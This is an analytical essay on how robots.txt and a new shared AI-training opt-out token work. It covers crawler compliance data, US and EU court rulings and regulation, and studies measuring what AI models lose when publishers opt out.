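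It also produces public commitments from four large companies. After Microsoft's start date, evidence that it trained on a newly crawled page despite a refusal would contradict a specific promise. OpenAI calls its participation "voluntary" and has not yet published the details of how it will implement the signal, so its promise is harder to test for now.

Publishers cannot use their server logs to check these promises, as they can with a Disallow rule for GPTBot, because the token permits fetching and restricts only what happens afterwards. A publisher that replaced its GPTBot rule with the token would therefore be less likely to detect a violation than one that kept both.

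AI crawlers can check robots.txt regularly even if those checks are a tiny share of their requests. Abu-Fadel reports that ScalePost, a company that measures AI visibility, tracked more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days. The four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests, of which only 0.15%, or about 1.5 million, were for robots.txt files. A crawler can reuse the file for a day, so one that checked 50 websites daily would need only 1,500 such requests over the 30 days. The percentage is low mainly because crawlers fetch so many other pages, although a combined total can't rule out a crawler that never checks.

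Cooper considers the lack of a preference for search the most important omission. Google and Microsoft have almost all of the web search market and could have offered websites a simple way to allow search and refuse training. The token also has no general setting for inference, which Cooper says has become the industry's main concern. Even if AI companies honored every training refusal, a news publisher could still lose readers to AI answers based on that day's articles. Microsoft's grounding setting partly addresses this, but it applies to only one company.

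SPUR, a coalition of publishers that develops technical standards, also objects to the process. Its technical lead, Alex Springer, called the companies' decision to back the draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of how standards work. Early adoption has a precedent, since crawlers followed Koster's file for 28 years before it became a formal standard. But this time an employee of one of the AI companies wrote the rule that is supposed to restrain them. If the companies' implementation becomes the norm first, publishers may have less influence over what the working group later agrees.

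Springer also reads the draft as treating training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. The older protocol has the same default, but it still disadvantages publishers. Many artists in the survey described earlier wanted to keep crawlers away but had never heard of robots.txt, and a new group name won't help them unless their hosting company adds it.

Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer of Raptive, an advertising company that works with independent publishers, called the token "window dressing", though he sees some value in it as one more control among many. The four companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl, so a company could keep its promise about its own crawling and still obtain the text. Springer makes a related point about grounding, saying that developers can use free credits from services such as Exa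 and Parallel to get publishers' content faster than they could negotiate a licence (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*).

### Does the token change the incentive to obey?

In the repeated game, the token mostly affects s, the share of B that a company loses after detection. Agreed wording makes it harder for a company to claim that it misunderstood a refusal, and a public promise gives customers and regulators a reason to care if the company breaks it. This effect will be weaker where companies apply the line differently or the definition of training remains unsettled.

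The token does little to raise π, the chance of detection. To know whether a company had left out a page it was allowed to fetch, outsiders would need to inspect its training datasets or get information from employees. An AI company could make detection more likely by letting an independent auditor compare its datasets with the robots.txt files in force when it collected the pages. None of the four has offered this as part of the shared opt-out.

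Making refusal easier could even hurt publishers by raising g. More websites would probably refuse, and each refusal adds to the text a company could gain by breaking its promise. In the example with equally valuable websites, g/B rises from 0.11 to 0.43 when refusals rise from 10% to 30%. A ratio of 0.43 is still below the limit of 0.9 at a 10% chance of detection, but far above the limit of 0.09 at 1%. Text from third parties lowers g, because a company that can buy a refused article has less reason to take it with its own crawler.

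With a shared rule, each company may also worry less that obeying will leave it behind the other three, but it could still fall behind companies outside the agreement. Meta has not committed to the token, although a spokesperson said it strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers had already obeyed robots.txt in tests, so the token changes least for them. ByteDance, whose Bytespider crawler ignored the file in the same tests, was not among the four companies that announced support.

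## Does the law make robots.txt binding?

American courts have not so far treated ignoring robots.txt as unlawful in itself. In the European Union, the law gives AI companies permission to copy web pages, but a refusal in robots.txt can take that permission away. The difference matters most to publishers too small to punish a company by blocking its crawler, because a lawsuit or a regulator's fine doesn't depend on other websites joining in.

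### The American rule against breaking access controls

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, CNET, PCMag and more than 40 other titles, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that GPTBot had scraped its websites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it. It accused OpenAI of copyright infringement and of violating section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

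Under the statute, a measure controls access if people normally have to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is one example. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, bypassing, removing or otherwise avoiding it without that authority.

A section 1201 claim was attractive because it might have avoided the hardest question in the case, whether AI training is fair use (a defence that permits some unlicensed copying). Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff has to link the circumvention to an infringement. The statute also allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each fetch counted as a separate act, fetching 10,000 forbidden pages would cost a company at least $2 million.

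Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. In passages quoted on Barry Sookman's technology law blog, Stein wrote that robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler can disregard the request and fetch a disallowed page without a key. Stein also held that disregarding a request is not circumvention, so the claim failed on both parts of the statute.

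Ziff Davis then proposed a more detailed amended complaint, which alleged that reputable companies set their crawlers to follow robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use the file against GPTBot. It also alleged that OpenAI reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Three days after his first ruling, Stein (2025) rejected the amendment as futile in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He assumed that the allegations were true, as judges do at this stage, but concluded that they didn't help Ziff Davis, because the file affects a crawler only if its operator chooses to make it comply.

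Nobody has proved the allegation about GPTBot. Even if it is true, GPTBot could have obeyed robots.txt on the test websites, where OpenAI had little to gain from ignoring the file.

### What the OpenAI rulings left open

Stein did not decide whether OpenAI infringed copyright by training on the articles, because OpenAI had not asked him to dismiss that claim. He also let Ziff Davis pursue claims that OpenAI contributed to its users' infringement and removed copyright information from articles, according to *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

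The main copyright claim will probably depend on fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco accepted that defence for training on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. But Anthropic still faced claims over keeping pirated copies, and Meta won largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. Neither case involved web pages whose owners had refused crawlers, so the rulings don't show how much weight a court would give to a refusal.

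Robots.txt can also help an American publisher by making it harder for a company to argue that it had permission. In *Field v. Google*, a court inferred a licence partly from a website owner's failure to exclude Google's crawler. Chang and He conclude that a copyright owner needs an explicit prohibition in robots.txt to rule out such an implied licence. They contrast *Field* with *Google v. Copiepresse*, in which a Belgian court held that the absence of a refusal did not authorise Google to use newspaper articles in its news service.

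Blocks that a crawler has to defeat have more legal force than robots.txt. Reddit sued Perplexity and SerpApi, which sells a tool for scraping search results, alleging that they had taken Reddit posts from Google's results by evading SearchGuard, a Google system that uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to keep bots out. As Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains, the court accepted that SearchGuard could be an access control even though people could read the same pages. The court compared the system to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents.

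The court also accepted that Reddit had plausibly lost licensing income, because Perplexity had less reason to buy a licence once it could get the posts through SerpApi. Publishers suffer this harm when AI companies can get around their refusals, and the judge treated it as grounds for a lawsuit. The ruling allows most of Reddit's DMCA claims to proceed but does not establish that the allegations are true. A California court dismissed Google's own DMCA claims against SerpApi because Google had not alleged enough about the terms of its licences.

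Some defence lawyers think such cases should fail earlier. Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, argue that plaintiffs may struggle to show standing, the concrete injury they need to sue in federal court. The Reddit court found that Reddit had standing, but other judges may disagree. It is also unclear whether a server-level block that only checks a crawler's name would count as an access control. Such a block is stronger than a robots.txt rule but much easier to evade than SearchGuard.

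### Contract, trespass and negligence

After the Ziff Davis ruling, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* named breach of contract as the other main theory emerging in the United States. Chang and He argue that a publisher can make an offer by posting a robots.txt file, which a company accepts when its crawler reads the file and then takes pages. In *Register.com v. Verio*, an appeals court held that taking a benefit while knowing its conditions can count as acceptance, even if nobody clicks "I agree".

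The contract theory is weakest for a publisher whose robots.txt disallows the whole site to all crawlers. Chang and He concede that such a publisher has offered nothing, so there is no contract to break. A publisher that opens its news pages and closes its archive would have a better argument. A publisher's terms of use could also require crawlers to obey robots.txt. LinkedIn's terms did, and a court found a breach of contract in its dispute with the data company hiQ.

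Even then, the company may reply that the publisher is really complaining about copying, which federal copyright law already covers. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim for this reason, and the Reddit court dismissed claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

An older case, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, connects robots.txt to trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property. eBay complained that a company's bots were straining its servers despite an instruction to stay out. The claim is better suited to a site overloaded by crawlers than to a newspaper that objects to a crawler copying its archive without straining its servers.

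The Ziff Davis ruling may also weaken trespass claims. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the ruling depended on the wording of section 1201 and so doesn't settle whether robots.txt is legally binding in general. But a scraper could cite the ruling to argue that robots.txt is not a "gate", the term the Supreme Court used when interpreting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. An appeals court had already declined to apply that law to hiQ's scraping of LinkedIn.

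To fill the gap, Chang and He propose that crawler operators owe websites a duty of care under negligence law. This duty could cover harm that doesn't involve damage to a server. Courts would first have to recognise it, so for now the proposal gives publishers little leverage.

In *Baidu v. Qihoo 360*, a Chinese court found another way to give robots.txt legal effect. It held that Baidu's file was a one-sided declaration, not a contract, but that Qihoo had breached commercial ethics by ignoring it, because Qihoo's own robots.txt file showed that it recognised the convention. Similar reasoning would fit an AI company that promises in its documentation to obey robots.txt and then doesn't.

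### How an opt-out works in the European Union

The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market requires member states, under Article 4, to provide a copyright exception for copying lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of text and data to produce information such as patterns). Under Article 4(3), rightholders can opt out of this exception by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content.

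Suppose a company copies a newspaper's articles in Germany to train a commercial model. If training counts as text and data mining, the company needs a licence only if the newspaper published a valid reservation before the copying. A reservation can therefore make unlicensed copying unlawful, which a robots.txt rule does not do by itself in the United States.

A separate exception covers scientific research by research organisations, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. A company that trains a commercial model cannot use that exception for its own copying, but researchers may lawfully include a page in a dataset even if the rightholder has opted out of AI training.

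European courts disagree on whether the mining exception covers training. In a case against OpenAI, a Munich court (LG München I, 2025) held that the exception covers copying to assemble training data but not copying during training. It also held that a model contains a reproduction of any text it has memorised. On this view, an AI company may need a licence even if nobody has opted out.

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took the opposite view in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advising on 3 November 2026 that the exception generally permits training (Szpunar, 2026). The case didn't require him to answer that question, and he warned that some of his views on such questions were provisional. If the Court eventually agrees with him, which training needs a licence will depend on whether rightholders have opted out. If it adopts the Munich court's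 approach, rightholders will rely less on opt-outs.

### What counts as a valid opt-out

EU countries have written Article 4(3) into national law in different ways. Lawenda reports that German law recognises an online reservation only if it is machine-readable, Polish law also mentions metadata, and Slovak law does not require any particular form. A Disallow rule is plainly machine-readable, but it is less clear whether it would satisfy the Polish wording.

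In the leading German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that built a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, for copying one of his photographs. The Hamburg regional court ruled against him in 2024 but suggested that an opt-out in ordinary language might be machine-readable. The city's higher court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the higher court relied on the general mining exception as well as the research exception. Preiss (2025), in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*, reports that the court found the opt-out invalid because machines could not read it.

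Kneschke took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. The judges could still decide the case on the research exception alone, without settling what form an opt-out must take. That would help LAION, but commercial developers would learn little from the ruling.

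Other courts have considered robots.txt directly, as Lawenda notes. The Budapest Court of Appeal treated the file as a machine-readable objection in a case about search indexing. But in a case about a news monitoring service, an Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. If other courts follow that reasoning, a publisher that refuses only GPTBot and ClaudeBot may not have reserved its rights against other AI companies. A general refusal, such as the shared training token, would be safer.

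Szpunar's opinion would make opting out easier. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar names both robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid ways to opt out. Even terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, which should become easier as language models improve. Counting terms of use would add few opt-outs at present, since by Lawenda's estimate fewer than 0.1% of sites in each of the five countries opt out there.

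### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishers receive none of that money, but they don't have to pay for the case.

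The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show how they meet the Act's duties. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt when they collect training data, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable signals. The commitment does not clearly cover user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Lawenda also points out that following the Code does not prove compliance with copyright law, and that rightholders can still use other appropriate forms of opt-out.

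The Commission has not decided which other forms companies must recognise. It opened a consultation on opt-out protocols in December 2025 and closed it in January 2026, but had published no list by October. Until it publishes one, a company can more easily argue that a newer signal, such as Shoptet's Content-Signal line, was not yet an accepted way to opt out.

Data protection law may also give robots.txt a role, since web pages often contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board published guidelines on scraping for generative AI in summer 2026. *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, by Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, criticizes them.

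### When a chatbot uses an article in its answer

The EU's top court has not yet ruled on generative AI, and its first case is mostly about grounding. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, alleges that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* reports that a Budapest court referred questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025 and that the judges heard arguments in March 2026. The judges, who are now deliberating, are not bound by Advocate General Szpunar's opinion, though Cornelißen notes that the Court often follows such advice.

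The case concerns press publishers' right over online uses of their publications, which protects the way an article is written but not the facts it reports. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), describes two factors that Szpunar would use to decide whether a chatbot has infringed the publisher's right to control copying. One is whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall. The other is whether its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

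Under this test, a publisher could complain about a close paraphrase of its investigation but probably not about a short answer that gives the main findings in new words. Such an answer may still keep a reader from visiting the publisher's site. Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

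The role of robots.txt is less certain here than in training. Szpunar accepts it as an opt-out from data mining, but his test for unlawful access refers to effective technical measures. If the Court reads that phrase as Stein read the American statute, a publisher that refuses a fetcher only through robots.txt would not meet the test. A paywall or an effective server-level block would give the publisher a stronger case.

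Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's reasoning depends on publishers being able to bargain, and no competition authority has found that they can. A legal right to refuse helps a publisher only if the publisher can bear the consequences of refusing.

### What a company risks by ignoring the file

The table compares the risks for a company that trains a commercial model.

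| What the company does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on a page that robots.txt refuses | A copyright claim, which fails if the training is fair use | A copyright claim without the mining exception as a defence, and a possible AI Act fine |
| Trains on a page with no opt-out | The same claim, but the company may also argue that it had an implied licence | Usually nothing on Szpunar's view, but possible liability on the Munich court's |
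| Evades a CAPTCHA or similar block to get the page | A section 1201 claim as well | Loss of the mining exception, which requires lawful access |
| Uses the page in a chatbot's answer | A copyright claim if the answer copies protected wording | A claim if it got the page unlawfully or the answer's wording can replace the article |

The company's expected cost, r in the bargaining model, is therefore higher in the EU if a rightholder can prove that the company ignored a valid opt-out. This is difficult to prove. One reason Szpunar called the training questions hypothetical is that Like Company had no evidence that Google had trained on its articles. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar suggests that rightholders use the summary of training data that the AI Act requires providers to publish. But a summary may show that a company used a newspaper's website without showing which articles it took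 or whether it fetched them before the opt-out.

American publishers may find proof easier to get once a lawsuit is under way, because each side can demand relevant documents from the other. In any country, a publisher also needs to show what its robots.txt file contained on the day the crawler fetched its pages. A publisher that blocks the Internet Archive may lose an independent record of its opt-out.

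Remedies also differ between the United States and Europe. An American court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, if the owner registered the copyright in time. A publisher could cite an ignored robots.txt rule as evidence that the infringement was wilful, although the company would reply that it believed the training was fair use. In Europe, a rightholder sues under national law, and Kneschke asked for both damages and an order to stop the use. Such an order is more useful before training than afterwards, because the company may be unable to remove one work from a trained model.

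Copyright also applies country by country, so if a company copies a European publisher's pages and trains on them in the United States, the publisher may have to rely on American law. Szpunar sees less difficulty in applying EU copyright to chatbot answers than to training outside the EU, and considers that the press publishers' right can cover those answers. The AI Act's preamble goes further, stating that a provider selling a model in the EU should respect opt-outs wherever it trained the model. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it does not create obligations of its own.

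### When the work is on someone else's website

Article 4(3) lets the rightholder opt out, but the website's operator controls robots.txt. Kneschke's photograph was on an image agency's site, and the Hamburg appeal court was willing to attribute the agency's reservation to him because the agency was his licensee under a contract. The same reasoning might help a freelance writer whose articles appear on a newspaper's website, if the newspaper opts out. If it doesn't, she can't change its robots.txt, and a reservation on her own website may not cover the copies on the newspaper's site.

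The Hamburg reasoning doesn't clearly cover platform defaults. Shoptet has a contract with each shop, but it provides software and doesn't usually license the shop's product descriptions to others. An AI company could argue that the merchant never expressly reserved any rights. The merchant could answer that she accepted the setting by keeping it, which is more convincing if Shoptet told her about it.

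In the United States, a host may be able to sue over content it doesn't own. The Reddit court held that the DMCA lets "any person injured" by circumvention sue, rejecting SerpApi's argument that only copyright owners can. A forum could therefore recover lost licensing income from a company that evades its block to take users' posts, without having to share the money with those users.

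## What does an AI company lose when websites opt out?

A company that obeys opt-outs avoids the legal risk of ignoring them, but it has less text for training its models and fewer pages for answering questions. How much it would pay to get that text back depends on v, how much more the content is worth to the company than its substitutes. Researchers have estimated part of this value by training similar models with and without the text of sites that opted out. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge, but publishers' text made more difference in medicine and in smaller languages. These experiments don't cover grounding, where a chatbot may need today's article and have no substitute for it.

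### The data compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call the loss from obeying opt-outs the data compliance gap. They compare two models that differ only in their training data. One learns from a whole dataset, and the other learns only from the sites in it that have not opted out:

```
gap = score with all the data − score with compliant data
```

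A positive gap means complying with opt-outs makes the model worse. The gap depends on the subject of the test, the size of the model and the amount of training text, so no single figure for the loss applies to every AI company.

Fan and colleagues measure the gap in two ways. The exact method is to train both models from scratch, which takes a lot of compute because each new comparison needs another full training run. The second method takes less compute. The researchers train one model only on compliant text, then copy it and continue training each copy on a different mixture that includes some of the refused text. If the shared training takes 90 billion tokens and each copy gets 10 billion more, comparing four mixtures takes 130 billion tokens instead of 400 billion. The result is only an approximation, because the refused text is introduced near the end of training.

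### Almost no loss in general knowledge

Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from the FineWeb dataset. Its source, Common Crawl, keeps pages it collected before a site opted out, so the team checked the sites' robots.txt files as of January 2025 and removed pages that the files disallowed for AI crawlers such as GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. This left 8% fewer tokens. The shares of news and science fell slightly and that of personal blogs rose slightly, but the mix of topics otherwise hardly changed.

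The team then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 100 billion tokens each. To simulate a refusal by the whole news industry, they trained a third model without data from 1,158 news sites, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. The table gives each model's average score on ten benchmarks, or standard tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
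| Everything | 42.5 |
| Without sites that had opted out | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news sites | 42.6 |

The gap is −0.3 points, meaning the model that obeyed opt-outs scored slightly higher, probably by chance. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the compliant model scored 57.5 and the other 52.2, and it is hard to see why obeying opt-outs would help with pronouns. Without WinoGrande, the compliant model trails by an equally tiny 0.3 points.

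But some of these tests could hardly have detected a loss, because both models did not much better than guessing. CommonsenseQA gives five possible answers to each question, so guessing would score about 20%, and the two models scored 20.8% and 20.2%. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, both scored 32.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Where gaps did appear

Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. The compliant model did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on resisting false claims written to mislead language models. The team suggests that science and medical sites contain much of the structured information, and that newspaper articles help models recognise false claims. Removing all the news sites did not lower scores on political claims or on facts that change over time, where journalism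 might seem most useful.

They used the cheaper method to look at individual fields. They started with compliant models and added back text from the largest news, medical, and maths and science sites that had opted out. These are the results for models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in total, of which the last 100 billion came from the mixture shown:

| Mixture | Questions from Reuters articles | Facts that change over time | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Health and science claims |
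|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant text only | 65.1 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News added | 64.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medical text added | 65.1 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science added | 65.3 | 51.9 | 61.6 | 45.6 |

Medical text raised both medical scores, by 1.6 and 2.4 points, which Fan and colleagues consider the only consistent effect among the three fields. The effect isn't much larger than the noise, since the scores for changing facts vary by 2.2 points without a clear pattern. They also report that the gaps on Pinocchio became less prominent with longer training, yet the medical gains in the table are larger than the changes after 100 billion tokens, when one score rose by 0.6 points and the other fell by 0.4.

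The weak result for news may partly reflect how little news the training data contained. The team added back about 1 billion tokens from ten news sites, compared with about 10 billion from the medical sites. The compliant dataset had 4.5 trillion tokens, so the news made up roughly 0.02% of the mixture. Training longer on compliant text alone made a much larger difference, raising the score on questions from Reuters articles from 52.9 at 100 billion tokens to 65.1 at 1.7 trillion.

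### Copies on other sites

Fan and colleagues suspected that smaller sites were making up for the missing publishers, partly by republishing their work. To check, they counted documents that shared a 50-word sequence with a page on nytimes.com. These made up 0.354% of documents in the full dataset and 0.267%, about three quarters of that rate, in the compliant dataset, which no longer contained nytimes.com itself.

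One match came from a personal blog that had republished an article about Google's quantum computing laboratory. Another came from a site that quoted a billionaire's opinion piece on conservation. A match doesn't show that a whole article survived, and the site that opted out is sometimes not the original source. MedicalXpress, a health news site, often carries press releases that other sites also publish. Removing MedicalXpress lowered the share of documents with matching passages only from 0.702% to 0.637%.

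In the bargaining model, exact copies lower q, the share of the value withheld, while other outlets' own reports lower v, the value itself. Fan and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two effects because the compliant model benefits from both. The gap in the experiment is therefore closer to qv, the company's loss from the refusals, than to v alone.

This gap is also the combined loss from all the refusals, and a single publisher with close substitutes accounts for very little of it. Since the gap is near zero, almost no single publisher could expect to charge much for improving a model's general knowledge. However, other sites have copies of news stories only because somebody paid for the original reporting. Removing newspapers from an existing dataset doesn't show what those sites would contain if the newspapers closed.

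Fan and colleagues did find some loss when they asked about the articles themselves. They used the AI model DeepSeek-R1 to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. A model trained on all the data answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% for a compliant model. That difference of 14 questions could easily be chance. The compliant model was also less likely to reproduce the articles word for word, which may be an advantage for a company worried about copyright.

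Much larger models did far better on the same questions. Without being given the articles, DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.8%. They may have trained on the articles or on copies, learned the facts elsewhere, or guessed from the wording. The small models' scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had learned very little from the articles. Testing them can't show how much a model that retains far more would lose when websites opt out.

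### Would larger models lose more?

Fan and colleagues make the same point about their own study and leave open whether the gap grows with model size. The best evidence at a larger scale comes from Apertus, a family of open 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models from Swiss universities. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training both models on 15 trillion tokens while applying opt-outs retroactively.

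One team ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large web datasets, then took the top million English and the top million non-English domains. For every site still online, they downloaded the robots.txt file as of January 2025. If it refused AI crawlers, they removed the blocked pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024, including those from years when the site had allowed crawling. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. They treated a missing file as permission, so pages from a newspaper that had opted out and then gone offline would have stayed in the data.

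The table compares Apertus with models from Meta and Alibaba that were not built under this rule.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The smaller Apertus model beats Llama on factual knowledge, but the larger one is 7.8 points behind. Perhaps larger models can remember rarer facts and the refused sites contained many of them. But the larger model may also have trained badly. It scored only 2.0 points higher than the smaller one, while Llama gained 13.5 points from a similar increase in size. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect they set its learning rate too low, so that the model changed too little at each training step. They also removed toxic text, used a training method that discourages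 memorisation, and devoted about 40% of the data to languages other than English.

Apertus shows that developers can obey opt-outs retroactively and still train a competitive model, at least at 8 billion parameters. It doesn't measure the data compliance gap, because that would require training a second model the same way but with the refused pages included.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports a similar result under a stricter restriction on training data. Its 7-billion-parameter models, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, were comparable to models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. Because the comparison uses equal amounts of text, it leaves out part of the advantage of a company that ignores licences and opt-outs, which would have more text to choose from.

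Developers can partly make up for lost text by training on good text more than once. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained small German models on 100 billion tokens each. A model trained about 3.6 times on 28 billion tokens of carefully selected text scored 39.2 on average, while one trained once on 100 billion tokens of random web text scored 34.4. The selection had kept only about 5% of the original documents, so losing 8% to opt-outs may not matter much in itself, though repetition can't supply facts that the remaining text doesn't contain.

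The amount of refused text has probably also grown since January 2025. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu pages from the million most visited websites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages whose sites refused Common Crawl access by August 2025. This isn't directly comparable with the 8% in the earlier study, which also covered less popular sites, but it suggests that a company applying opt-outs retroactively today would lose more.

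### How tests can miss the loss

An average over general benchmarks gives little weight to facts that appear on only a few websites. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, tests many such facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version, left out questions whose source websites had adopted robots.txt controls from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This cut the number of questions by 30.4%, from 2,664 to 1,855.

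Removing the questions respects the publishers' wishes, but it makes the revised benchmark worse at measuring what a company loses by obeying them. Refusing sites supplied only 8% of the tokens in Fan and colleagues' dataset, yet they were sources for almost a third of these questions. Sites that people consult for obscure facts seem to opt out disproportionately often.

A small gap in points can also be worth a lot of money. A company that sells an assistant to hospitals might pay well for the two or so points that medical text seemed to add, while a company with a general chatbot might not notice them. These studies indicate where v is likely to be high or low, but they can't be used to set the price of a licence because none of them converts scores into revenue.

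### Archives in smaller languages

There is so much English text online that other sources can easily make up for one missing publisher. There is far less in Norwegian, and Norway's government asked the National Library for evidence to help it design a compensation scheme for authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on 40 billion words without publishers' protected books and newspapers and the other on 82 billion words that included them. After the same amount of training, the second model did 6.73% better on average.

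The team also continued training the first model separately on different kinds of text. Newspapers improved its performance by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The extra training itself may account for some of the gains, but the fiction model also got extra training and performed worse.

The advantage almost disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that a model that has already seen enough text may gain little from more, or that Mistral may already have trained on similar material. In the first case, Norwegian publishers would have little to sell to a large AI company. In the second, their text could be valuable, but the company would already have it.

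After seeing the results, some rights-holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that let the library use their text. The team then could not release some of its models, including the one trained without publishers' protected text, because its data had included newspapers covered by those agreements. The team removed the affected newspapers, about 1 billion words, and trained replacements that performed about as well.

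*Reading the News* (Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2026), a Swedish study, found larger gains from a single publisher's archive. The researchers took 21.7 million articles that Bonnier News had published since 1991, removed duplicates and poor-quality text, and continued training an existing 8-billion-parameter model on the rest, mixed with code, English text and other Swedish text. On a scale where guessing scores about 0, the version that did best on factual knowledge improved from 60.1 to 71.4 on general-knowledge quizzes and from 20.6 to 42.2 on facts about Sweden.

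Apertus 8B scored 18.4 on the same Swedish facts, so training on the open web had not taught it many of them either. Some of the improvement may come from the other Swedish text, which included Wikipedia, and in early tests a smaller model trained on the archive alone got worse. The study measures what an archive can add to an existing model, which an AI company needs to know when considering a licence. Fan and colleagues instead measure what opt-outs take away from a web dataset.

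On EuroEval, a general benchmark for Swedish, the same model's average fell from 58.7 to 57.4. A company that looked only at this score would conclude that the archive had made the model worse. Borggren and colleagues point out that parts of EuroEval are machine-translated or written by language models and may not measure knowledge of Sweden well.

An owner of a large archive in a smaller language, such as Swedish, may have a high v because few other sources contain the same facts. But fewer customers speak Swedish than English, so a large improvement in Swedish could still earn an AI company less than a small improvement in English.

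### Old articles for training, new ones for answers

An article can remain useful for training for years, so a developer that can't get it has time to find a copy or another source. Grounding often requires the article on the day it is published. A chatbot whose model finished training in June can answer a question about a court ruling that December only by retrieving a page that reports it.

Having the relevant article helps a model answer questions even about older events. When Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the relevant New York Times article, its accuracy on their questions rose from 91.7% to 99.0%.

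A new article's v still depends on who else is reporting the story. War coverage overlaps heavily, but an exclusive investigation has no substitute until competitors confirm the story or other sites repeat it. The quality of the substitute matters too. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) recommends that AI search companies improve their answers by drawing more on popular and reputable sources, which are the sites most likely to opt out.

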